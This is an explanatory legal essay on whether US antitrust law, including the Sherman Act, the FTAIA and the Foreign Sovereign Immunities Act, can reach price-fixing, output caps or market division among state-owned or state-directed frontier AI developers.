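# Can antitrust law reach collusion by state-owned or state-directed AI developers?

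## State-backed AI developers and the antitrust rules on cartels

Antitrust law, called competition law in most countries outside the United States, forbids rival firms from agreeing on things they would otherwise compete over. Its main target is the cartel, an agreement among competitors to fix prices, limit output or divide markets. Only a few companies build the most capable AI systems, and governments have begun to buy stakes in some of them, give them orders and make requests of them. If these companies formed a cartel, some could cite their government's involvement as a defense. Oil-exporting states and Chinese makers of vitamin C have tried that defense in American courts, with mixed results.

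The answer would matter most if a group of states agreed that only approved developers, or licensees, could build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) and that all licensees had to follow common rules. No such licensing regime exists as of December 2026, so any claim about licensees is an inference from law made for other industries.

### Which agreements US law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 (*15 USC 1*) outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy in restraint of trade among the US states or with foreign nations. A violation is a felony, punishable by a fine of up to $100 million for a corporation and, for an individual, a fine of up to $1 million, up to ten years in prison, or both. According to slides from the U.S. Department of Justice, a corporation's fine can instead reach twice the gain or loss from the crime. To convict, prosecutors must show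 that the defendant knowingly joined a conspiracy to restrain trade and that the conspiracy involved interstate or foreign commerce.

Section 1 applies only if there is an agreement. Two developers that match each other's published price changes without agreeing to do so have not broken it, however high the price ends up. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a complaint must fail if it alleges only parallel conduct and a bare assertion of conspiracy. An agreement also needs at least two separate parties. Under *Copperweld v. Independence Tube* (1984), a parent company and its wholly owned subsidiary are a single enterprise and cannot conspire with each other. Two developers wholly owned by the same government might try to invoke that rule, but developers backed by different governments could not.

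Taken literally, section 1 would ban nearly every commercial contract, since every contract restrains somebody. Courts have therefore limited it to unreasonable restraints, and they presume some agreements unreasonable without further inquiry. These agreements are illegal *per se*, which means that once the plaintiff proves the agreement, the defendants' reasons for it are irrelevant. Price fixing and market division are the standard examples in Justia's *Antitrust Law Cases Outline*. In the classic case, *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies had bought surplus gasoline from independent refiners to keep up prices in the Midwest. The Supreme Court rejected the evils of cut-throat competition as a defence.

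Most other agreements come under the rule of reason, which examines a restraint's effect on competition. Under the steps the Supreme Court set out in *Ohio v. American Express* (2018), the plaintiff must first show substantial harm to competition in the relevant market. The defendant may then offer a procompetitive justification, such as that the agreement made a better product possible. If it does, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive arrangement would have achieved the same benefit. These cases require economists and documentary evidence, they often take years, and defendants usually win. A plaintiff can therefore gain a large advantage by persuading the court to treat an agreement as per se illegal.

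An agreement on a common price is not always illegal per se. In *Broadcast Music v. CBS* (1979), organisations representing composers sold blanket licences to their whole catalogues for a single fee. This was literally a shared price, but the Court declined to condemn it per se because the blanket licence was in effect a new product that no composer could sell alone. AI developers that pooled their safety testing, or built a common tool for detecting misuse, could make a similar argument.

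Licensees would have a harder time arguing that competition itself is dangerous. The National Society of Professional Engineers made this argument in 1978 to defend an ethics rule that barred its members from competitive bidding, saying that low bids would lead to shoddy and unsafe structures. The Supreme Court rejected the argument even under the rule of reason, because Congress had already chosen competition and a trade association could not reopen that choice. An agreement among licensees to do less because doing more is unsafe would conflict with that decision unless a government was involved in the agreement.

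### Who can bring a case, and what they can win

The Sherman Act and the Clayton Act of 1914 are the two basic American antitrust statutes. The Justice Department's Antitrust Division, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and private persons who allege economic injury can enforce them (Congressional Research Service 2005). Only the Justice Department can prosecute. Its manual for federal prosecutors, *Identifying Sherman Act Violations*, says criminal cases are most likely to involve price fixing, bid rigging, or competitors dividing up territories or customers. Most US states also have their own antitrust laws, which state attorneys general or private plaintiffs enforce, according to the FTC's guide to the subject.

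Private plaintiffs have a strong incentive to sue. Under section 4 of the Clayton Act, in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, anyone whose business or property suffers from an antitrust violation recovers treble damages (three times the loss), plus the costs of the suit and a reasonable attorney's fee. A plaintiff can also ask a court to stop the conduct. The federal government recovers treble damages too when it is the injured customer, under the U.S. Code's *15 U.S.C. § 15a*, which could matter a good deal if federal agencies were buying model access from members of a cartel.

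Two judge-made rules affect who can recover damages in these suits and from whom. Under *Illinois Brick v. Illinois* (1977), federal damages generally go only to direct purchasers, so a company that buys model access from a developer can sue for the overcharge, while one that buys through an independent reseller usually cannot. Each cartel member is also liable for all the damages and cannot make the others contribute, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Texas Industries v. Radcliff Materials* (1981). If a state-owned member escapes through some defence, the claimant may therefore still be able to recover the full damages from any private members left in the case.

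Foreign governments can be plaintiffs too. India, Iran and the Philippines sued American drug makers over the price of antibiotics, and in *Pfizer v. Government of India* (1978) the U.S. Supreme Court held that a foreign nation could recover treble damages like any other injured person. Congress cut this back in 1982. A foreign state now normally recovers only its actual loss and its costs. To get the threefold sum it must meet four conditions:

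- its own purchase must be the kind of commercial activity for which it would have no immunity from suit;
- it must waive every defence based on its status as a state against claims brought in the same action;
- it must engage primarily in commercial activities;
- it must not have acted as a procurement entity for itself or another state.

The definition of "foreign state" for this purpose comes from the statute on sovereign immunity and includes some state-owned companies. A state-owned firm that overpaid a cartel for model access could therefore recover two thirds less in damages than a private firm would.

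The European Commission and China's State Administration for Market Regulation apply their own competition laws, rather than the Sherman Act, to harm in their own markets. They can open a case whether or not anyone sues in the United States.

### What licensees could agree on

Vipra, an AI policy researcher, and Korinek, an economist, gave an early account of collusion among AI developers in *Market concentration implications of foundation models* (2023). They wrote that the companies could collude on price, release dates, performance metrics and evaluations, but they knew of no examples at the time. They were worried because a leading model costs a great deal to train and very little to run for one more customer, so the market tends towards a few large sellers, who might be able to set the price for the best models.

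A licensing regime would probably strengthen that tendency. Cartels often break down because newcomers undercut them, and a licence requirement keeps newcomers out by law. Common rules would also give the licensees reasons to meet, and perhaps to report their computing capacity to a shared body. Each could then more easily check whether the others were keeping to an agreement.

The most obvious agreement would set a common price for model access. Developers mostly charge businesses published rates per token (a short fragment of text), so a member that openly undercut the agreed price would be easy to catch. An agreement can be price fixing even if it doesn't name a price. In *Catalano v. Target Sales* (1980), beer wholesalers had agreed to stop giving retailers short-term credit, and the Supreme Court treated that as price fixing. Licensees that agreed to end free tiers or volume discounts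 would be in much the same legal position.

Recent price cuts suggest how much a cartel could cost customers. Liu (2026), in *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices*, reported in August that OpenAI would cut the prices of two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra, by 80% and 20% respectively, and that Anthropic had abandoned plans to raise the price of its Sonnet 5. A business that had been spending $1 million a month on Luna would pay $200,000 for the same use after the cut. If a cartel had blocked the cut, the business would have lost $800,000 a month, and its treble damages would be $2.4 million for each month. An agreement that included both American and Chinese licensees would remove the competitive pressure that Liu describes.

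**Capacity and training compute.** Competitors can raise prices by limiting output, even if they never discuss prices. If licensees agreed to cap the computing capacity they use to serve customers, access would become scarce, and a court would very likely treat the cap like price fixing. Developers are currently spending heavily to add capacity. DeepSeek, one of China's leading developers, ended its long refusal of outside money partly to pay for computing capacity, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* (2026).

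A cap on training compute, the computation used to build a model, is harder to classify. It slows the improvement of future products without affecting the supply of present ones, and a licensing regime might well impose such a cap for safety. Licensees would be following a rule if they obeyed the public cap, but would be making their own agreement if they privately settled on a lower one. Vipra and Korinek point out that lower output may even benefit society where models cause safety problems or unemployment. That argument is economically sound, but it is a weak defence for a private agreement after the engineers' case.

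Licensees could also divide countries or customers among themselves, each staying out of the other's home region or leaving the other's government clients alone. This is per se illegal, and in public tenders it can become bid rigging, in which rivals agree beforehand who will win. Evidence could be hard to interpret when the developers are state-backed, because a government may simply prefer to buy from its national developer, and a foreign rival may not bid because it expects to lose. Proving a cartel would require something more, such as a promise between the two developers.

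**Release dates and evaluations.** An agreement to hold back new models restricts quality and timing, and its legal category is less certain. In a loosely similar case in 1969, the Justice Department sued the large American car manufacturers for allegedly agreeing to hold back pollution controls, but the case ended in a consent decree without a ruling on the merits. Paying subscribers have now sued over an alleged slowdown agreement among four US AI developers, as Huamani (2026) reported in September in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. Vipra and Korinek suggest that companies evaluating one another's models could also agree to be lenient. They would be more tempted to do so if a licence depended on passing the tests.

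### Four kinds of state backing

"State-backed" covers several relationships that the law treats differently. A government may own a majority or minority stake in a developer, order it to do something, or merely permit what it does. More than one of these can apply to the same company. But a ministry can own all of a company's shares without ever discussing prices, and a regulator can give a company binding orders without owning any of it.

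Humain, a Saudi company, is a clear current example of majority state ownership. The Public Investment Fund, the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, launched it in May 2025. On 1 November 2026 the fund and Aramco, the national oil company, jointly announced that Aramco had acquired 49% through a wholly owned subsidiary and that the fund kept 51% (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Aramco Acquires 49% Stake in HUMAIN*, 2026). The Saudi state is also Aramco's majority shareholder, so it has an interest in Humain through both owners. *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection* (Abdel Azim, 2026) reports that Aramco is to contribute about $2.6 billion in cash during 2026. Humain plans 3 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by 2030.

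Humain is better known for infrastructure than for frontier models, though it develops Allam, an Arabic-language model. Its ownership may change. Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026) described preparations in September for a possible public share offering, with no size or firm date. If Humain sold enough new shares, the fund's holding would fall below half. That threshold matters in American immunity law, and so does the state's holding its shares through other entities.

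**Minority stakes** held by the state can be small and indirect, as DeepSeek shows. Two state-owned telecoms companies, China Mobile and China Telecom, were among the investors in its second outside funding round, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (20 November 2026). The investors hold their shares through a partnership that owns 17.3% of DeepSeek. China Mobile put in about 7.7% of the money, which works out at roughly 1.3% of the company (0.077 × 0.173). Even if the state owned every investor in the partnership, which is far from the case, their joint holding would be well short of a majority. The state's total share is harder to establish, because there was an earlier round and, as AsiaOne notes, a private company like DeepSeek has no routine duty of disclosure.

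The Chinese state also holds interests in several developers at once. Chen (2026), in *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips*, found that it had invested in both DeepSeek and its competitor Zhipu through national funds, local investment vehicles, state-owned enterprises and privately managed funds. State-affiliated investors supplied over 90% of the committed capital that one data provider tracked in China's private-equity market in 2025, up from just under 79% in 2021. That figure covers the whole market and does not measure state control over any single developer. Still, a shared investor could pass information between rivals, and an antitrust claimant would want to know whether it had.

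President Trump confirmed in June 2026 that US officials were also considering public stakes in AI companies (Deutscher, 2026, *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*). The following month, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government a 5% stake and had suggested that other US developers hand over similar stakes. Reuters could not immediately verify the report (BNN Bloomberg, 2026, *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake*), and The Irish Times called the talks early (2026, *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake*). Because the talks concerned only a possible stake, they should not be counted as state ownership.

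**Binding orders** require conduct that the company has no lawful way to refuse. Reuters reports that Anthropic suspended access to its most advanced models in June 2026 because of a US government order to keep the technology from foreign nationals, and that the government lifted the curbs on 30 June. The order restricted supply, as a cartel might, but it was addressed to one company and did not involve an agreement among rivals. It also shows a difficulty that any developer relying on an order as a defence would face. A government may require a result but leave the company some choice of means, and someone must then work out how much of the conduct the order required.

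**Permission** covers cases where a government approves of conduct, encourages it, asks for it or declines to stop it, while the company remains legally free to do otherwise. OpenAI delayed the wide release of GPT-5.6 in late June 2026 after a request from the Trump administration. A request is more than bare permission but less than an order. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, sought permission itself in September, when he wrote that it would help if the US government would mediate "or at least enable" talks among developers about slowing down, as Huamani reported.

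State permission can be hard to distinguish from state compulsion. On 20 September 2026 a vice minister at China's market regulator promised cost investigations and price inspections of firms that engage in "malicious low-price competition", according to Global Times' *China's top market regulator to curb 'involution-style' competition* (2026). The statement covered the economy generally and did not single out AI. A Chinese developer that raised its prices afterwards might say that it had been told to. Its customers could reply that a warning against reckless discounts is not an instruction to fix prices with competitors.

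A foreign state-backed developer sued in an American court might raise four defences. *Sovereign immunity* protects a state, and some state-owned companies, from being sued in another state's courts. The *act of state doctrine* stops US courts from ruling that a foreign government's official acts on its own territory are invalid. *Foreign sovereign compulsion* is the defence that a foreign government required the conduct. *Comity* lets a court decline to hear a case out of respect for another country's laws and interests. None of these defences covers conduct that the US government ordered or requested, because the United States is not a foreign sovereign in its own courts. A developer that acted on such an order or request would have to show that federal law authorised its conduct.

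| Kind of backing | Example | Defence it might support in a US court |
|---|---|---|
| Majority ownership | Humain, 51% held by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund (November 2026) | Sovereign immunity |
| Minority stake | China Mobile's indirect holding of about 1.3% in DeepSeek (November 2026); talks on a 5% US stake in OpenAI (July 2026) | None from the stake alone |
| Binding order | US order that led Anthropic to suspend models (June 2026) | If the order is foreign: foreign sovereign compulsion, and the act of state doctrine where the suit challenges the order itself. If it is American: federal authorisation |
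| Permission | US request that led OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6 (June 2026) | If the permission is foreign: comity, at most. If it is American: federal authorisation, if a statute provides for it |

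## When US antitrust law covers conduct abroad

Before a court considers any of those defences, the claimant must show that the Sherman Act covers the conduct. The test is the same for private and state-owned foreign developers. Part of it is the effects doctrine, the judge-made rule that a country's competition law covers conduct abroad that harms its own market. The rest comes from the Foreign Trade Antitrust Improvements Act of 1982 (FTAIA), which limits how far the Sherman Act covers foreign commerce.

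### From territory to effects

The Supreme Court began with almost the opposite rule. In *American Banana v. United Fruit* (1909), one American company accused another of monopolising the banana trade and getting Costa Rican soldiers to seize its plantation. Justice Holmes found it surprising that anyone would argue that an act of Congress governed events in Central America. He wrote that the law of the place where a person acts almost always determines whether the act is lawful, and that applying American law instead would interfere with another sovereign's authority. Under that rule, AI developers that met abroad to fix American prices would have a good defence.

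The Court soon retreated from Holmes's rule, as Transnational Litigation Blog's *Throwback Thursday* recounts. In 1913 and 1917 it applied the Sherman Act to monopolies over transport routes between the United States and other countries. The facts of *United States v. Sisal Sales* (1927) were nearly identical to those of the banana case, but the Court applied the Act because the defendants had brought about forbidden results inside the United States. Holmes's rule was arguably out of date from the start, since by the late 1880s, according to the blog, criminal law around the world already held people answerable where their acts did harm.

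Raymond observes in *A New Look at the Jurisdiction in ALCOA* that these early cases applied the Act abroad to American corporations. The Second Circuit went further in *United States v. Aluminum Co. of America* (1945), usually called *Alcoa*, which it decided as the court of last resort because too few Supreme Court justices could sit. Aluminium producers from Canada and Europe had formed a company called the Alliance to limit their output. Under their 1936 agreement, each producer had a quota, which included exports to the United States, and paid a royalty on anything it made above that quota. Judge Learned Hand held that the agreement was illegal, even though foreign companies had made it abroad, if they intended to affect American imports and did affect them.

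Hand required both intent and effect because almost any limit on supply in Europe or South America might have repercussions in the United States, and Congress could not have meant to outlaw all such limits. But once the government had proved intent, the Canadian company had to prove there was no effect. Showing that American imports had risen from about 15 million pounds a year to about 33 million was not enough, because they might have risen further without the quotas. Licensees accused of limiting output would have the same problem if their only defense was that American use of AI had grown.

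In *Hartford Fire Ins. Co. v. California* (1993), the Supreme Court endorsed the effects doctrine, holding that the Sherman Act applies to foreign conduct that was meant to produce, and did produce, some substantial effect in the United States. The plaintiffs accused London reinsurers, which sell insurance to other insurers, of conspiring to withhold cover for certain American risks. The Court let the claims proceed although British law permitted the conduct. The doctrine also covers criminal prosecutions. In *United States v. Nippon Paper* (1997), a federal appeals court allowed a criminal case over price fixing that had allegedly taken place entirely in Japan.

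### The 1982 statute, step by step

*Hartford Fire* left open whether the FTAIA had changed the effects doctrine or only written it down. Lower courts now treat the statute as a test of its own, and in most cases as a stricter one. A court can work through it in this order:

1. Does the conduct involve trade with foreign nations? If it is purely domestic, the FTAIA has no role and the Sherman Act applies as usual.
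2. Is the trade import trade? Congress kept imports out of the FTAIA's exclusion, so the Sherman Act still covers them.
3. If the trade is foreign but is not import trade, does the conduct have a "direct, substantial, and reasonably foreseeable effect" on commerce within the United States, on imports, or on an American exporter's business? If not, the claim fails.
4. Does that effect give rise to the plaintiff's own claim?

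In *Seagate Tech. LLC v. NHK Spring Co. Ltd* (9th Cir., 8 January 2026), Judge Lee gives a simple example of import trade. If Japanese carmakers fix prices in Japan and ship the cars to the United States, the Sherman Act applies. In *Seagate* itself, NHK, a Japanese company, had pleaded guilty to fixing the price of suspension assemblies, small parts inside hard drives. Seagate's companies in Asia bought the parts there, and about a third later reached the United States inside finished drives. The court held that this was not import trade, because the imported product was the drive.

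The last question comes from *F. Hoffmann-La Roche v. Empagran* (2004). Vitamin makers had fixed prices worldwide, and distributors that had bought their vitamins outside the United States wanted to sue in an American court. The Supreme Court held that they could not if their losses were independent of the harm to American buyers. Other countries have their own competition laws, and the Court did not want American treble damages to override their choices about remedies. It also declined to have judges weigh foreign interests case by case, an approach it called "too complex to prove workable". American importers later stressed this point in Animal Science Products' *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*.

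When the case went back to the lower court, the distributors argued that their losses abroad depended on the cartel raising American prices too. Otherwise, they said, foreign buyers would have bought cheaper vitamins from the United States and the cartel would have collapsed. In 2005 the D.C. Circuit accepted that this might be true but still rejected the claim. It required the effect in the United States to be the proximate cause of the foreign loss, meaning a close and direct one, and not just something the cartel needed in order to work. Foreign buyers of model access could make a stronger version of the distributors' argument, since access is easy to resell across borders, but it would probably fail for the same reason.

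### What makes an effect direct

The appeals courts disagree about the word "direct". The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, adopted the strictest reading in *United States v. LSL Biotechnologies* (2004). An Israeli company had agreed with an American one not to sell certain long-lasting tomato seeds in North America. The Justice Department argued that, without the agreement, the Israeli company might have developed better seeds, Mexican growers might have planted them, and Americans would have had better winter tomatoes. The court held that an effect is direct only if it follows "as an immediate consequence" of the defendant's conduct, and that an effect that depends on uncertain later developments does not qualify. It took this definition from cases interpreting "direct effect" in the sovereign immunity statute.

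The Seventh Circuit rejected that definition in *Minn-Chem v. Agrium* (2012). American buyers had accused producers in Canada, Russia and Belarus of restricting the supply of potash, a fertiliser ingredient. The producers allegedly negotiated high prices in China, India and Brazil, then used them as a benchmark for American sales. The court read "direct" to require only a reasonably proximate causal link, and it let the buyers' claims go ahead. It relied mainly on the fact that the immunity statute refers only to a "direct effect", whereas the FTAIA also requires the effect to be substantial and reasonably foreseeable. The court reasoned that the foreseeability requirement would add very little if "direct" already meant "immediate".

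The Second Circuit in New York adopted the same reading in *Lotes v. Hon Hai* (2014). Lotes, which made USB connectors, said rivals had shut it out of the market by refusing to license their patents. PYMNTS's *US ruling creates divide over 1982 precedent on foreign trade* reports that neither side sold products in the United States and that a trial judge had dismissed the suit. The appeals court thought the trial judge had read "direct" too strictly, because a price rise can pass through several layers of a supply chain and still be a proximate result of a cartel. Lotes still lost because higher American prices had not caused its exclusion from the market, though they might have resulted from it.

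*Minn-Chem* fits the words of the statute better, but the Ninth Circuit has kept its own definition, which Judge Lee repeated in *Seagate*. The Supreme Court has not resolved the disagreement.

### American customers who pay a fixed price

The Sherman Act clearly applies if a licensee abroad sells model access to American businesses at a price it has agreed with its competitors. *Price-Fixing at the Pump* (Rueda 2001) quotes the antitrust scholar Eleanor Fox's observation that the FTAIA's limits on the Sherman Act do not, on their face, apply to foreign export cartels that sell into the United States. The Chinese vitamin C makers, which supplied 80% of American vitamin C imports by the end of 2001, were in that position. When importers sued, the makers did not dispute that the Sherman Act covered their conduct, and instead based their defense on their government's role.

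A licensee could argue that model access is not import trade because it is a service. Judge Lee described import trade as goods that Americans buy from abroad, and an American who sends a prompt to a server in another country receives no goods. But even if a court accepted the distinction, the American customer would still be paying the inflated price, which is a direct effect under either definition. Courts have split on whether an import claim must also pass the direct-effect test, and *Seagate* left the question open, according to *Ninth Circuit Rules US Antitrust Law Applies to Ex-US Sales* (Goldstein, Rudofsky and colleagues, 2026). The answer should not matter for a direct sale to an American customer.

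It could matter if the licensee sells only to a foreign software company that builds the model into a product it sells to Americans. Model access would then resemble the hard-drive part, and the claimant would have to prove a direct effect. *Illinois Brick* would also make it harder for the American customers to sue, though the Justice Department could still prosecute.

### Foreign customers who pay the same price

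Suppose an American company and a French company each pay a licensee $1 million a month, and $400,000 of each payment is the cartel's overcharge. After trebling, the American company can claim $1.2 million for each month. The French company, if it negotiated and bought in France, can normally claim nothing under the Sherman Act and would have to use European or French law. A foreign government that buys access for its own ministries is in the same position, because the FTAIA also limits the suits that *Pfizer* allowed.

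A single worldwide price list would not be enough to support the French company's claim. In *DRAM*, a 2008 case about computer memory chips, a foreign buyer argued that US prices had driven prices everywhere else. The Ninth Circuit said that other forces might have affected the foreign prices, and that a correlation between US and foreign prices did not prove that one had caused the other.

Recent rulings on digital services have also limited claims by foreign plaintiffs. In March 2026 Judge James Donato dismissed a claim by Connor Hurley, a Canadian who had bought apps through Google's store, because the case concerned "Canadian consumers purchasing products in Canada", as MLex's *'Thematic copycat' of Epic Games antitrust suit dismissed by US judge* (2026) reported. Hurley's theory was that Google's 30% commission on American sales led app developers to charge Canadians more. The Washington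 Legal Foundation (2026), which filed a brief supporting Google in Hurley's appeal, argues that the developers' freedom to set their own prices breaks the chain of causation. Many people use AI models through apps, so foreign users of those apps would have the same problem if they sued in the US. French developers also relied on a theory of global harm in a 2023 case against Apple, which Swanson and Lazarus's *Antitrust Ruling Shows Limits Of US Laws Global Reach* (2024) presents as a warning to foreign plaintiffs.

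*Seagate* is the important exception. Seagate's purchasing team in Minnesota negotiated prices with NHK every quarter, and its companies in Thailand and Singapore had no say over the price, quantity or timing of their orders. The Ninth Circuit held that the inflated American price could therefore have directly caused the overcharge in Asia, and sent the case back to the trial court to examine the evidence. Multinational companies might well buy model access in this way, with a US headquarters negotiating one contract and foreign offices buying under it. If so, the foreign offices could have a claim for treble damages.

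The Supreme Court may close that opening. NHK Spring (2026) has asked it to take the case, calling the Ninth Circuit the first court ever to allow such a claim. NHK Spring's *Reply Brief of Petitioners* (2026) adds that the ruling conflicts with *Motorola v. AU Optronics* (2015), in which the Seventh Circuit refused to let Motorola sue over its foreign subsidiaries' purchases. Judge Lee's answer was that *Motorola* was decided on who had standing to sue. The docket for *NHK Spring Co., Ltd. v. Seagate Technology LLC* (2026) shows that the justices invited the Solicitor General on 5 October 2026 to give the government's view. By late November they had not decided whether to hear the case.

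**Market division** might give some foreign companies a better claim. In one case, junior hockey leagues allegedly split the United States and Canada into three recruiting territories. The trial court held that the FTAIA barred the Canadian players' claims, and the players' appeal to the Ninth Circuit was still pending in May 2026 (Steele, *Hockey Players Urge 9th Circ. To Revive U.S. Antitrust Claims*, 2026). The American Antitrust Institute (2025), which supports the players, argues that an agreement keeping a foreigner out of the American part of a market harms that person through its effect in the United States. If the players win, a foreign reseller of model access could use the same argument against licensees that agreed to keep it from selling to American customers.

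### A worldwide cap on training compute

The hardest case is a private agreement among foreign licensees not to train models above a certain size, even though their licences allow larger ones. The agreement harms Americans by preventing a better model from appearing, without raising the price of any existing product. Whether US antitrust law covers this kind of harm is unsettled.

*Alcoa* helps the claimant. Hand reasoned that a general limit on production can be presumed to affect all markets evenly, and the licensees could hardly say they expected a worldwide cap not to affect their American customers. But the aluminium quotas restricted a product the companies already made and sold, and Hand decided the case 37 years before Congress required a direct effect.

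In the Ninth Circuit, *LSL* would probably defeat the claim. The harm from the missing model, like the harm from the missing tomato seeds in *LSL*, depends on research that might have failed. A licensee could add that the bigger model might have been too expensive to sell, or that its government might have blocked the release.

A claimant would do better in Chicago or New York, where courts would ask whether the cap was a reasonably proximate cause of the loss. Good evidence might include a licensee's own plans, such as a training run it had scheduled and paid for but cancelled after the agreement. An agreement to hold back a finished model would be even easier to connect to American customers, because the model would already exist. Without such evidence, even these courts might find the effect too remote.

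Much of this difficulty disappears if an American licensee joins the cap, because its sales to American customers are domestic commerce, which the FTAIA does not cover. For the same reason, the subscribers who sued four American developers in 2026 over an alleged slowdown have a much easier time on this point if they bought their subscriptions in the United States. They would still have to estimate the value of a model that was never built.

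## When a state-owned developer can be sued in a US court

Once a claimant has shown that the Sherman Act covers a cartel's conduct, any member owned by a foreign government will probably seek dismissal on grounds of sovereign immunity. Until 1976, the State Department in effect decided such requests. Foreign governments pressured the department, and its decisions became inconsistent, as Justice Kavanaugh recounts in *Exxon Mobil Corp. v. Corporación CIMEX* (2026). Congress passed the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 (FSIA) so that courts would decide instead. Under the Act, a foreign state is immune from suit unless an exception applies.

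The FSIA helps a state-owned defendant even if it turns out not to be immune. A judge hears the case without a jury, and the defendant can appeal an adverse ruling on immunity before trial. The dispute over immunity can take years. Exxon sued two Cuban state companies in May 2019, and the parties were still arguing about immunity when the Supreme Court ruled in June 2026.

### Which companies count as part of a foreign state

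The FSIA treats an "agency or instrumentality" of a foreign state as part of that state, and a company can be one. The definition appears in the U.S. Code's *Findings and declaration of purpose* (2023). A company must meet three conditions:

- it is a separate legal person;
- it is an organ of a foreign state, or a foreign state or one of its political subdivisions owns a majority of its shares or other ownership interest;
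- it is not a US citizen and was not created under the laws of a third country.

The Supreme Court read the ownership condition narrowly in *Dole Food Co. v. Patrickson* (2003). Farm workers from four Latin American countries had sued Dole in Hawaii over pesticide injuries, and Dole had brought in two Israeli chemical companies, Dead Sea Bromine and Bromine Compounds. Both claimed to be instrumentalities of Israel. In the mid-1980s Israel had owned all of Israeli Chemicals, which owned the two companies through a chain of majority stakes. The Court held that neither had ever qualified as an instrumentality, because the state itself must hold a majority of a company's shares. Israel's control over their operations, however extensive, could not substitute for direct majority ownership.

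The same rule could leave a state-owned AI developer without immunity. Suppose a finance ministry owns 100% of a holding company, which owns 80% of a developer, which owns 100% of the company that signs contracts with customers. The ministry has an 80% economic interest in both the developer and its sales company but owns no shares in either directly, so only the holding company qualifies by ownership. If the ministry had instead bought 51% of the developer directly, the developer would qualify, even though the state's economic interest in it would be only 51%.

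Justice Breyer, dissenting on this point with Justice O'Connor, thought the rule put form over substance. State holding companies are common, he wrote, and a suit against a subsidiary can cause just as much diplomatic trouble as one against its parent. *The Immunity of Foreign Subsidiaries under the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act* (Lang and Bales, 2015) reports that a trial judge in New York had proposed looking at the state's beneficial interest before the Court ruled. That test would presumably have counted the ministry's 80%. Breyer's reading fits the Act's purpose better, but the majority's is far easier to apply, because a judge can usually settle the matter from a share register without investigating how a ministry runs its companies.

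*Dole* also held that a company's state ownership is judged on the day the claimant files suit. A developer that was 51% state-owned throughout a cartel loses its status if the state sells down to 49% before anyone sues. A government could also protect a company by buying a direct majority stake after the cartel ended but before the claimant filed. The Court accepted such results because foreign sovereign immunity is meant to spare states the inconvenience of a lawsuit, not to free them from worry while they do business.

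The Saudi sovereign wealth fund owns 51% of Humain. If the fund is itself only an agency of the Saudi state, Humain is one tier too low to qualify for immunity by ownership. In *Filler v. Hanvit Bank* (2004), the Second Circuit held that South Korean banks were not immune because the government held its shares in them through a deposit insurance corporation.

Humain could reply that the fund is the Saudi state itself. Courts often decide whether a body is part of the state by asking whether its core functions are governmental or commercial. The D.C. Circuit used this test in 1994 when it held that Bolivia's air force was part of the state. A fund that invests public money for profit would have more difficulty meeting the test than an air force. Even if Humain won the argument, a share offering that took the fund's stake below half before a suit was filed would end the status Humain gets from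 state ownership.

A company that fails the ownership test can still claim to be an organ of the state. A case note titled *Sovereign Immunity* describes an example involving Icarom, an Irish company. The Ninth Circuit found that Ireland did not own a majority of it, but sent the case back for more facts on whether it was an organ. The Second Circuit weighs five considerations:

- whether the state created the entity for a national purpose;
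- whether the state actively supervises it;
- whether the state requires it to hire public employees and pays their salaries;
- whether it holds an exclusive right in its country;
- how the state's own law treats it.

A subsidiary can qualify as an organ of a foreign state even if the state owns it only through another company. In 2008 the Ninth Circuit held that Powerex, which sold electricity for a power company owned by British Columbia, was an organ of the province, although the province held its shares only through that company. A national AI laboratory that a government had set up by decree and staffed with civil servants would have a good claim to organ status. A privately founded developer would have a weak claim, even if it were its country's only licensee and could call its licence an exclusive right. A court would probably give government supervision little weight, because all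 licensees would be supervised, including the purely private ones.

The FSIA does not protect every company in a state-owned group. If a state-owned developer sells to Americans through a Delaware, Singapore or Cayman Islands subsidiary, the developer's immunity does not cover that subsidiary. If the subsidiary took part in the cartel, the claimant can sue it as an ordinary company, and under *Texas Industries* it would be liable for all the damages.

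### When the claim is about business

Even a developer that counts as part of a foreign state can lose its immunity through the commercial activity exception. According to the U.S. Code (2010), the exception applies when the claim is based upon one of the following:

- a commercial activity that the state carries on in the United States;
- an act it performs in the United States in connection with a commercial activity elsewhere;
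- an act outside the United States, in connection with a commercial activity elsewhere, that causes a direct effect in the United States.

The FSIA does not really define "commercial"; it only tells courts to consider an activity's nature and disregard its purpose. The Supreme Court turned this into a workable test in *Republic of Argentina v. Weltover* (1992). Argentina, short of dollars, had issued bonds to refinance debts it had guaranteed. When the bonds came due in 1986, it extended the time for payment by presidential decree. Two Panamanian companies and a Swiss bank, which together held $1.3 million of the bonds, refused the new terms and sued in New York.

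Argentina said it had issued the bonds to stabilise its currency, something only a government would do. The Court held that the motive was irrelevant. A state acts commercially when it does the type of thing a private party does in a market, such as issuing bonds, rather than regulating the market as a sovereign. The Court also found a direct effect in the United States, because money due at a New York bank had not arrived.

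Selling model access passes this test easily. Private developers sell the same service on much the same terms, so it does not matter whether a government created its developer to secure technological independence or to project influence abroad. A state-owned developer that contracts with and bills American businesses is also carrying on business in the United States.

In 2023, during antitrust litigation between LIV Golf and the PGA Tour, a federal magistrate judge in California applied the exception to the Saudi sovereign wealth fund that now controls Humain, and ordered it to hand over documents. She found that the fund had been the moving force behind LIV and that this was commercial activity. The parties dropped the litigation before an appeals court could rule on the fund's objections, so the decision has little weight as precedent. But a court would probably apply the same reasoning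 if the fund helped to organise a cartel of AI developers.

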